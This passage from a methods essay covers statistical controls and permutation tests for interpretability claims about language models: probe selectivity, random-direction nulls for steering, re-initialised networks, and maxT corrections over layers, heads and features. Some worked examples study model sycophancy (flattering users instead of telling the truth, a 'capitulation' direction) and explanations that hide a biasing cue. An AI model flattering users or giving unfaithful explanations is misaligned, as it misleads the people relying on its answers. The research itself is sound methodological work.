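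A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its advantage of 0.1 points on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. With the hidden layer cut to ten units, the probe still reached 97.2% on parts of speech, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

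The choice of layer can also depend on whether the researcher uses accuracy or selectivity. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because word identity is easier to read from it.

Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language account of the same work, compares control tasks with baselines that use random representations. A random baseline shows what accuracy a probe can reach before the layers that combine words into context are trained, but not how much the probe can do by memorising. In one comparison, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on the random baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the second layer. The probe must therefore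 have relied less on word identity there, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer encodes little about parts of speech.

There are two main objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they remove ambiguity. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible probe for a control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which isn't true of real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Replacing the trained model with a random one substantially reduced control accuracy under all three of the paper's probing methods. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the representation, which makes it safer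 for comparing two probes on one layer than for comparing two layers. Researchers still use control tasks to put probe scores in context, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

### Random directions

Many interpretability claims concern the effect of adding a direction to a model's activations, which is called *steering*. The usual control is an *isotropic* random direction, drawn so that every direction is equally likely. In a space of d dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 5,000 dimensions this is about 0.014, so nearly every draw is almost perpendicular to the direction under test. A larger effect than these draws produce therefore doesn't show that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

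Luo and colleagues compared isotropic directions with two controls that match the steering direction more closely. Their steering direction, in one layer of Qwen3-14B, was the average difference in activations within 128 pairs of examples that contrast flattering a user with telling the truth. One control drew random directions within the activations' top eight principal components. The other flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which amounts to swapping labels within pairs and refitting.

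Directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The experimenters therefore scaled every direction until it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead matches the size of the edit, giving the random direction the same magnitude as the real one at each position in the text.

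The real direction shifted the behaviour score by 4.23. Each control had 320 draws:

| Control | 95th percentile of the shift | Draws beyond 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Random signs within pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

The real direction beat the first two controls at the planned threshold of 0.01. It failed against random signs, with a p-value of 5/321, or about 0.016. All four draws that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were largely the same direction.

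A short calculation explains why the random-sign directions stay so close. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences within pairs and u the real direction, scaled to length 1. After random sign flips, the average's component along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The average's total length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The √n cancels in the ratio, so the cosine has a standard deviation of roughly

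A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

It depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference, and adding pairs doesn't reduce it. For this layer, A is 0.61, close to the measured 0.58.

The test is still valid if labels within a pair are exchangeable. But when the control shares much of the real direction, the direction may fail the test only because the two are too similar to distinguish. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the p-value, which doesn't require running the model again.

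### When a matched control stops discriminating

Activations vary far more along some directions than others, but an isotropic draw favours no direction. A *covariance-matched* random direction is drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so it favours the directions along which they vary most. This control can fail without any obvious sign, even though it looks fairer than an isotropic draw.

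Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found such a failure while measuring whether a model's directions for refusal and moral judgement overlap. Some language models have a few dimensions with enormous activations. Dimension 458 held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and dimension 788 held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all covariance-matched random directions lined up with these dimensions. The 95th percentile of the cosine between random directions was 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, so a real pair of directions in Qwen would need a cosine above 0.995 to stand out. In OLMo-3, whose largest dimension held only 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

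The 59% figure understates how concentrated the variance was. If the other 41% had been spread thinly over many dimensions, the 95th percentile would have been only about 0.74. Reblitz-Richardson also reports the *participation ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which estimates how many dimensions the data effectively occupy (the λ are the variances along the principal components). For Qwen it was 1.0, so a single direction held nearly all the variance, possibly because other dimensions rise and fall with dimension 458.

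Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, measured on activations from the same kind of position, and then recompute both the directions and the null. This standardisation raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. The conclusion for OLMo-3, which never had the problem, was the same before and after, so standardising didn't create the result there.

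Standardising can give the opposite result from another repair, which is to remove every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one measurement of refusal, the refusal direction scored 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls after standardising, but 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55 after removal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null can fix such a case, and that the researcher has to measure at another position or with another prompt format.

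A covariance-matched null can also be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on whatever caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that captured which option the cue named, erased them from the activations, and measured how far the next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation moved towards the probabilities for a different cue.

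In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions reconstructed the cue's effect on held-out activations with an R² of 0.95. Erasing them had a small but clear effect, about 0.28% of the shift from changing the cue, and it exceeded the effect of covariance-matched directions in all three random seeds. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the cue labels and refitted with the same procedure. The refitted directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, well over the 50% limit set in advance. With only the covariance-matched control, the result would have looked specific to the cue.

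The refitted control is stricter than the untrained random direction that Tigges and colleagues used because it goes through the same fitting as the finding. It may also be stricter for the reason Luo and colleagues identified. Eftekharizadeh's shuffled directions are still combinations of real differences between cues, so they may partly point along the true cue direction. The cosines between the shuffled directions and the true one would help to separate the two explanations. Shuffling each question separately also links more pairs of answer options than the real data do, as Eftekharizadeh acknowledges.

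Here too, edits along directions of equal length can differ in size, because erasing a direction removes only the activation's component along it. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edits from shuffled directions were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of those from the cue direction, so edit size doesn't explain the failure. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B passed both controls when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue component instead of erasing it. But in that test the cue edits were about three times as large as the shuffled ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which could account for the pass.

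### Surrogate activations

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with patterns in the joint activity of many neurons, such as rotations over time. In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham proposed testing whether these patterns follow from simpler features of the recordings. Li's *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* lists three such features: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and correlations across neurons.

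Ordinary shuffling can't preserve all of these properties together. As *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains, shuffling time points keeps the number of dimensions the activity occupies but destroys its smoothness, and shuffling conditions does the reverse. Elsayed and Cunningham instead treat the recording as an array with three axes (time, neuron and condition) and compute the means and the covariances along each axis. They then draw artificial recordings from the most random distribution that has those means and covariances on average.

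Researchers can use a series of controls, each matching more features of the data than the last. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses one set of surrogates that matches only the covariances over time, a second that also matches those across neurons, and a third that also matches those across stimuli. If a pattern is stronger in the data than in the first set but no stronger than in the second, adding the covariances across neurons is enough to produce it.

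The result also depends on the size of the recording. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found that neural rotations were distinguishable from those in 1,000 surrogates when the analysis included every neuron, but not when it included only enough neurons to match the few muscle signals available. Failing to distinguish a pattern from surrogates in a small recording is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

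For a language model, the three axes could be token position, activation dimension and prompt. A researcher would have to check that the matched statistics don't already determine the result she claims. Suppose she reports that a model's average activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle. The covariances between the days determine the distances between the seven points, and therefore the shape. Surrogates that match these covariances will tend to form the same circle, so she can't use them to test for it. She could use them to test a claim about something the covariances don't determine, such as whether the order of the days interacts with position in the text.

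### Re-initialised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared trained networks with re-initialised copies in three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks and tenfold cross-validation.

For sentiment, the experimenters again used averaged activations, from 1,000 film-review sentences, and trained a linear probe at every layer of trained BERT and of its random copies. Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the same layer in the randomised networks, although the advantage over them grew in the later layers. For a layer to pass at the 0.05 level, at most four of the 100 controls could match or beat it. With this probe on these averages, the experimenters therefore couldn't establish that training added sentiment information, but the result doesn't show that it added none.

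The part-of-speech probes used individual words from 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the randomised networks, and their margin over those networks was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the input word vectors, so the comparison should measure how much the trained network adds.

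In the third experiment, the experimenters fitted a linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or word piece at the input, and randomised only the layers above. R² was about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained model's late layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

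*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this last result as confirmation that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain, but the comparison doesn't quite establish that. Random layers lose some of the information in the embeddings, so a trained layer that only passed the embeddings along would keep an R² near 0.45 and easily beat a control at 0.38. To show that the later layers add spatial information, a researcher would also need to compare them with the embeddings.

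A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and any of them could raise the score. A control that randomises less leaves fewer possible explanations. A researcher can re-initialise a single block to see whether the effect depends on it, or use a checkpoint from partway through training to see whether the structure was already there. Another option is to rotate the activations at random, which keeps every distance between them but mixes up the individual neurons. This is a suitable control for a claim that single neurons carry a concept, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation and score the same. The p-value would then always be 1, as with the invariant score in *AgentFairBench*.

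### Including the choice in the control

None of these controls corrects for a search by itself. In the BERT experiments, each layer of the trained network was tested separately against the same layer in the controls, so a researcher who reports the best of 12 layers still has to correct for 12 tests. With 100 controls, the smallest possible Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 12/101, or about 0.12. She would need at least 239 controls for any layer to reach 0.05. If she instead picks the best layer separately in every randomised network and compares the trained network's best layer with those, the 100 controls give one p-value for the whole search, which can be as low as 0.0099.

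The same applies to any other choice that depends on the results. *Same Evidence, Different Target* chose the strength of the probe's regularisation from the data in one test, and repeated that choice in every permutation. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* looked for a component of brain activity that tracks the evidence for a decision. Its score was the largest absolute correlation among the top ten components, computed identically on the real recordings and on each surrogate. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark, gives a permutation formula that recomputes the maximum over layers in each permutation. Its final test uses a single score registered in advance, so it needs no correction across layers.

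Controls can become much harder to beat when they are tuned by the same search as the method being tested. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered models with vectors for particular languages, choosing the layer, strength and position by performance on validation data. It found that the same search could partly adapt even random vectors to the task. On a set of maths problems in 12 languages, the real vectors averaged 65.87 and random vectors of the same length averaged 62.43. The real vectors scored higher in ten of the 12 languages.

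## Repeating the whole search on randomised data

To correct for a search, a researcher can repeat the entire search on randomised data and compare her best result from the real data with the best results from the randomised data. She then doesn't need to know the effective number of candidates or the shape of their null distributions. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze the search family and the rule for choosing a winner, including how to break ties.
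2. Run the search on the real data and record the winning score, T.
3. Randomise the data with a control that suits the claim, for example by swapping labels within pairs.
4. Rerun every step that depends on what was randomised, such as splitting the data by label, fitting, tuning and choosing a layer.
5. Record the highest score, whichever candidate achieves it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are B of these null maxima.
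7. Compute p = (1 + number of null maxima at least as large as T) / (B + 1).

Step 4 takes the most work. If the researcher shuffles only labels, the activations stay the same, so the language model has to process the texts only once, but she must refit every probe. Sion's grid, for example, has 408 fits, so repeating it 199 times would take about 81,000 fits.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026), a study of predicting health from wearable sensors and phones, sketches a proof that this test keeps the false positive rate at or below the threshold. The proof treats the whole analysis as one function that turns a labelled dataset into a number. If the labels are exchangeable, the real labelling is as likely as any shuffled version to give the highest number, however complicated the function is. The function has to be the same for every labelling, so the proof covers only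 choices made inside the frozen procedure. Alve warns that the test can't correct for choices someone made while developing the procedure on earlier results.

### Nineteen shuffles of four layers

Suppose a researcher correlates the first principal component at each of four layers with the sentiment of 200 sentences, and plans to report the layer with the largest absolute correlation. She then shuffles the labels 19 times. These are invented results:

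| Labels | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real** | 0.04 | 0.09 | **0.15** | 0.11 | **0.15** |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 | **0.16** |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shuffle 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Shuffle 6 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
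| Shuffle 7 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | **0.17** |
| Shuffle 8 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Shuffle 9 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shuffle 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shuffle 11 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | **0.18** |
| Shuffle 12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shuffle 13 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Shuffle 14 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
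| Shuffle 15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Shuffle 16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Shuffle 17 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shuffle 18 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Shuffle 19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Layer 24 scores highest on the real labels, at 0.15. Its score never exceeds 0.14 in the shuffles, so its p-value against its own null is 1/20, or 0.05, which just passes. But in shuffles 3, 7 and 11 a different layer scored above 0.15, and she would have reported that layer instead. Against the null of maxima, the p-value is therefore (1 + 3)/20, or 0.20, and the result fails.

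### How many repetitions

As with a single candidate, the added 1 counts the real result as one more draw from the null, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1).

Leaving out the added 1 gives p = 0 whenever no randomised score reaches the real one, and no later correction can fix this, because any multiple of zero is zero. If someone tests 2,000 unrelated candidates, each against its own 100 shuffles, about 20 will beat all their shuffles by chance, get p = 0 and survive a Bonferroni correction of any size.

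Luo and colleagues found that also correcting for multiple tests raises the number of repetitions needed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) measured how much deleting a direction from a model's activations reduced its performance, and compared the drop with those from deleting 500 random directions. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. The paper ran eight such tests and applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. This raised the smallest possible value to about 0.016. With only 100 random directions it would have been about 0.08, so none of the eight tests could have passed at 0.05.

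B also affects the precision of the estimated p-value. If the exact p-value is 0.04, an estimate from 199 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.014 and may fall on either side of 0.05. With 1,999 shuffles, the standard error is about 0.004. Alve reports each p-value with a confidence interval for this uncertainty. The researcher should fix B in advance, because adding shuffles until a result passes is another search.

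### Using the correlation between candidates

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this use of the maximum to Westfall and Young (1993). Statisticians call it the *maxT* method. It gives every candidate a corrected p-value, because the researcher can compare any score with the same null maxima.

The Bonferroni correction adds up each candidate's chance of a false positive as if false positives never coincided, though they often do in correlated layers. The maxT method accounts for this automatically because each shuffle applies the same labels to every layer, so similar layers also get similar scores in the shuffles.

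Suppose the null scores of 29 layers are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. In a one-sided test at 0.05, Bonferroni requires a score of about 2.9 standard errors. The largest of the 29 null scores exceeds 2.2 standard errors only 5% of the time, so maxT requires a score of 2.2. A layer whose true effect is 2.9 standard errors would pass Bonferroni half the time and maxT about three quarters of the time. If the layers were independent, the two thresholds would be almost the same.

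*Step-down testing* can identify further candidates after the winner. The researcher ranks the candidates by their real scores and compares the highest with the null maxima over the whole family. If it passes, she removes it from the family, recomputes each null maximum over the remaining candidates, and tests the next one. She stops when a candidate fails. She can reuse the same shuffles throughout. A later candidate's corrected p-value can't be lower than an earlier one's.

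For example, suppose layer 24 in the table had scored 0.20 on the real labels. It would pass with p = 0.05, because none of the 19 null maxima reaches 0.20. Layer 32 is next, at 0.11. Eight of the maxima over all four layers are at least 0.11, which gives p = 0.45. When the maxima are taken over only the three layers other than layer 24, seven are at least 0.11, and the p-value drops to 0.40. The gain is small here, but it grows when many strong candidates pass early and leave the family.

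All this requires one assumption beyond exchangeability, called *subset pivotality*. Shuffling the labels removes every real effect, but even if some layers do track sentiment, the shuffles must give the right joint null distribution for the layers that don't. This holds if the activations of those layers, taken together, are independent of the labels.

Repeating the search on shuffled labels can fail when the search compares several groups in pairs. Suppose a researcher compares true, false and unresolved statements along one direction, and the unresolved ones are far more spread out. Shuffling all three labels together mixes unresolved statements into the comparison of true with false, which gives that comparison the wrong null distribution. The test can still detect that the three groups differ, but it can't reliably identify which pair differs. For each pair, she should shuffle only the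 labels of the two groups involved, then correct for testing three pairs.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A maximum is meaningful only if the scores are comparable. If a search mixes accuracies in per cent with correlations, an accuracy of 51 will rank above a correlation of 0.9. Problems also arise when the scores are of the same kind but their null distributions differ in width.

Suppose a search covers two probes scored by the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 0.5. Under shuffled labels, the first probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the second's has a standard deviation of 0.11. The second probe scores above 0.68 in 5% of shuffles, so the 5% threshold for the maximum of the two scores must be at least 0.68. If the first probe scores 0.62 on the real labels, it falls below the threshold despite being four standard deviations above chance. The test still controls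 the false positive rate, but it can hardly detect anything in the first probe.

Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each candidate's null mean and dividing by its null standard deviation before taking the maximum. They must transform the real and shuffled scores in the same way. Alternatively, they can replace each score with its rank among that candidate's shuffled scores, which also works for null distributions with irregular shapes. Ranks need many more shuffles, however. With B = 19, all candidates whose real scores are higher than all their shuffled scores tie for first place.

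*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows how a standard deviation can mislead. The experimenters scanned 784 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a Qwen language model with about 7 billion parameters. The best head scored 0.840, and twelve heads exceeded the 95th percentile of the null maxima, which was 0.821. But the protocol also required a head to exceed its own null mean by two standard deviations. For the best head, that threshold was 0.924, so the experimenters recorded the model as failing.

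For 150 of the 784 heads, this individual threshold was higher than the threshold for the maximum over all heads. They attribute this to heavy-tailed null distributions, which a mean and standard deviation describe poorly. They also ruled out the possibility that the best head was nearly inactive, because its activations were about twice as large as the median head's. The maximum in each shuffle is at least as large as any single head's score, so the best head can have scored above 0.821 in at most about 5% of shuffles. It would therefore also have passed an individual rank-based test at the 0.05 level.

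### The best pair of layers in two models

Researchers who compare whole models now disagree about differences in scale. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow. Researchers often test it by feeding two models the same inputs, comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other, and reporting the most similar pair of layers.

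Gröger and colleagues identify two ways in which larger models can look more similar by chance. One is that the chance score of some measures rises with the number of dimensions. For example, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities among inputs in the two models, and its expected value for unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. The chance score of *mutual k-nearest neighbours*, the fraction of each input's k closest neighbours that the two models share, doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

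The number of layers also matters, because more layers give more pairs to search. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average highest score that chance would produce. The gap between this bound and the typical chance score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it is about a quarter larger for 2,304 pairs than for 144.

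They correct for both by shuffling which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other, then searching for the best pair again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method and explains why every layer of the second model must receive the same shuffle. A shared shuffle preserves the relationships among that model's layers and breaks only the link between the two models. If each layer were shuffled separately, the layers would vary more independently than they do in the real data, and the null maxima would usually be too high.

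Gröger and colleagues found that the upward trend in CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared after this correction. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others, but the distances between them didn't match.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes how to interpret the lost trend, arguing that the threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the pair with the highest chance score. Suppose one pair of layers has a chance CKA of 0.60 and an observed CKA of 0.60, while another has a chance CKA of 0.10 and an observed CKA of 0.55. The threshold is around 0.60, so the test misses the second pair even though its similarity is far above chance. Because the highest chance scores can rise as models grow, the correction could remove a genuine trend. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance value is the same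 for every pair. Standardising each pair of layers against its own shuffles before taking the maximum would help to show how much of the trend was lost because of the way the threshold is set.

Recordings over time need a different kind of shuffle. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares models of EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, over a sequence of time windows. Neighbouring windows are alike, so shuffling them freely would destroy structure that each sequence has on its own. The experimenters instead shift one sequence by some number of windows, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and apply the same shift to every layer before they take the maximum. With n windows there are only n − 1 shifts besides the real alignment, so they compute them all. This removes the random error from sampling shuffles, but the p-value can't fall below 1/n.

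### Permuting only after the choice

One shortcut is to choose the winner on the real labels and then rerun only that candidate on shuffled labels. Alve measured the harm this does in simulated data with 40 participants and no real effect. The full procedure used cross-validation within the training data to choose among several ways of predicting a participant's label, then measured how well the chosen one did on held-out participants.

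| Candidates | False positive rate, shuffling after the choice | False positive rate, repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 |

With eight candidates, the 95th percentile of the null was 0.667 under the shortcut and 0.719 when the choice was repeated. The shortcut's threshold was therefore about 0.05 too low.

Each row uses only 25 to 30 simulated datasets. The rate of 0.240 is 6 false positives in 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.45. The rate of 0.100 is 3 in 30, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.05. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the shortcut fails with eight candidates, but much weaker evidence that it fails with four.

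A related mistake is to compare the best member of one group with a typical member of another. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tested whether one layer's attention heads shift towards a passage more than the heads of three control layers do. The layer's largest shift was 4.5 times the controls' median but 1.16 times their maximum. Comparing median with median gave 1.90. When the experimenters shuffled the heads among all four layers, the maximum-to-median ratio for a randomly chosen layer was 3.46, so most of the 4.5 came from comparing a maximum with a median.

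They reported the ratio of medians without a p-value because their claim was about a layer and they had measured only four. If the four layers were interchangeable under the null, even the most extreme one would have a p-value of 1/4.

A direction fitted to the labels can also introduce the shortcut. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to bodies with national or global reach. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of the two lowest levels from the mean of the two highest to get an axis. The roles' positions along this axis had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their levels in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

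When Qin and colleagues kept the axis fixed and shuffled the levels, none of 20,000 shuffles matched this correlation, giving a p-value of 1/20,001. When they rebuilt the axis from the shuffled levels each time, the p-value was 0.131 for Qwen and 0.071 for Llama. The rebuilt axes did well because most of the roles they ranked had also been used to build them. A role randomly labelled "high" pulls the average for high roles towards itself, so it tends to rank high on the axis.

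The axis's closeness to the first principal component of the roles, with a cosine of 0.97 in Qwen, also remained significant when compared with axes rebuilt on randomised data (p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0007). The failed rank test doesn't show that the levels are unordered, because random labels already produce correlations so high that a real ordering could exceed them only slightly.

A better test of ordering uses roles that were not used to build the axis. Qin and colleagues also built axes from seven domains, such as healthcare and housing, and tested them on an eighth. The average rank correlation was between 0.887 and 1.000 in all eight combinations of model and position they examined. However, the role descriptions in every domain followed the same templates, so the axes may partly track recurring phrases.

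### The best of 29 layers

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) repeated an entire scan of layers. The data were 45 pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini took the difference in activations within each pair, found the main direction of these differences, and measured how well it separated true from false statements in held-out pairs. Separation was best at the 16th layer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.938.

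Vicidomini then repeated the scan 200 times, each time swapping the true and false labels at random within each pair and recording the best layer's score. These maxima averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. Even with random labels, the average is above 0.5 because each maximum is the best score from 29 layers. None of the maxima reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

In this case, repeating the search takes little compute. Swapping labels reverses differences but doesn't change the line along which they mainly spread, so each layer's direction stays the same except for which end counts as "true". Only the choice of end, the scoring and the choice of layer need repeating.

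A larger set of 250 pairs from two public datasets gave a best score of 0.638, also with p = 0.005. This score would have been unremarkable among the maxima for the 45 pairs, but chance scores vary less with more data. A threshold from one dataset therefore can't be used for another, even when the model and search are the same.

The test accounts for the choice of layer, but it can't show that the direction represents truth specifically, because true statements may also be more familiar or predictable than false ones, and swapping the labels removes any link with those properties too. Vicidomini also found that the sentence format mattered. With a full stop after the last word, both statements in a pair end in the same token, and the score at the input embeddings is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the score there averaged 0.534 across six models, because the final token was the word that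 differed.

### The largest of 32,000 features

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, searched about 32,000 sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen3-1.7B. They asked the model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones about recipes or car repair. They then compared each feature's average activation on 1,633 introspective answers that used certain philosophical words with its average on 1,994 practical answers. The largest difference was 31.55. They randomly reassigned the answers to the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55.

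They used raw differences because their z-scores were unreliable on shuffled data. Each z-score divides a feature's difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all features in the same dataset. After shuffling, nearly all the differences are small noise, so the standard deviation is tiny and the largest noise difference can get a bigger z-score than the largest real one. Standardising each feature by its own spread across shuffles, as the maxT method usually does, avoids this problem. With raw differences, features with large and variable activations dominate the null maxima, so features with smaller, less variable activations are less likely to pass.

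Feature 32345 has the largest difference, but it came only 15th in the ranking that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used to choose features. Their top-ranked feature had a raw difference of 11.87, still well above 3.34, so it also passes against these maxima, with a corrected p-value of about 0.03 or less.

The shuffles treat every answer as independent, but the model gave 100 answers to each of 40 questions. Answers to the same question are likely to be similar, so the researcher should shuffle whole questions between groups, keeping each question's answers together. In the worst case, all answers to a question would activate a feature equally, and the data would amount to about 20 questions against 20. Chance differences would then be roughly 9.5 times larger. The average maximum would rise to about 14, above the top-ranked feature's 11.87, and the upper end of the range would rise to about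 32, close to the record difference of 31.55. The true correction is probably smaller, but these p-values aren't reliable without it.

The shuffles also leave out an earlier step of the search. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the philosophical words because they were common in the introspective answers and rare in the practical ones. Repeating the full search would mean choosing words again after each shuffle.

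### Attention heads that two measurements agree on

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, searched 192 attention heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B for heads that matter both for text and for other kinds of data. One measurement was a copying score, which is how strongly a head attends to earlier forms of the current word in English sentences. Bektursun also trained a small interface that let the model handle tasks such as copying strings of bits, then switched off one head at a time and measured how much the errors increased. Four heads that ranked first or second on at least one task were also among the top 38 by copying score.

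If the two measurements were unrelated, the probability that four given heads all fall in the top 38 of 192 would be

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.0013.

Bektursun then shuffled the copying scores among the heads 10,000 times, allowing for more choices in each version of the test. The last column below gives the values I would expect from the same formula if the scores were independent.

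| Choices repeated in the null | Reported p | Expected p |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score, top 38 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three attention scores, top 38 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| Copying score, best of top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 | 0.0042 |
| Both choices | 0.0133 | 0.0125 |

The p-value in the second row is lower than expected. Three independent scores give the four heads three chances to rank highly, so it should be about 0.004. Sampling error is only about 0.0006, too small to explain the gap. Strongly overlapping scores could lower the value towards 0.0013, but they should also lower the last row, which matches three separate rankings. The second test may have merged the three scores by taking each head's highest score, which would produce a single ranking and no extra chances.

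The shuffles also kept the four heads fixed. That would be harmless if Bektursun had chosen them only by switching heads off, since the copying scores would have played no part in the choice. But five heads ranked first or second on some task, and the fifth, which came 114th for copying, was left out of the test. The null therefore has to include the probability that at least four of five heads would rank highly. Bektursun gives this as 0.006, but doesn't adjust it for the other choices. With three independent scores and a choice of cutoffs up to the top 50, it rises to about 0.05. Overlap between the scores would lower this, but the evidence is still much weaker than 0.0013 suggests.

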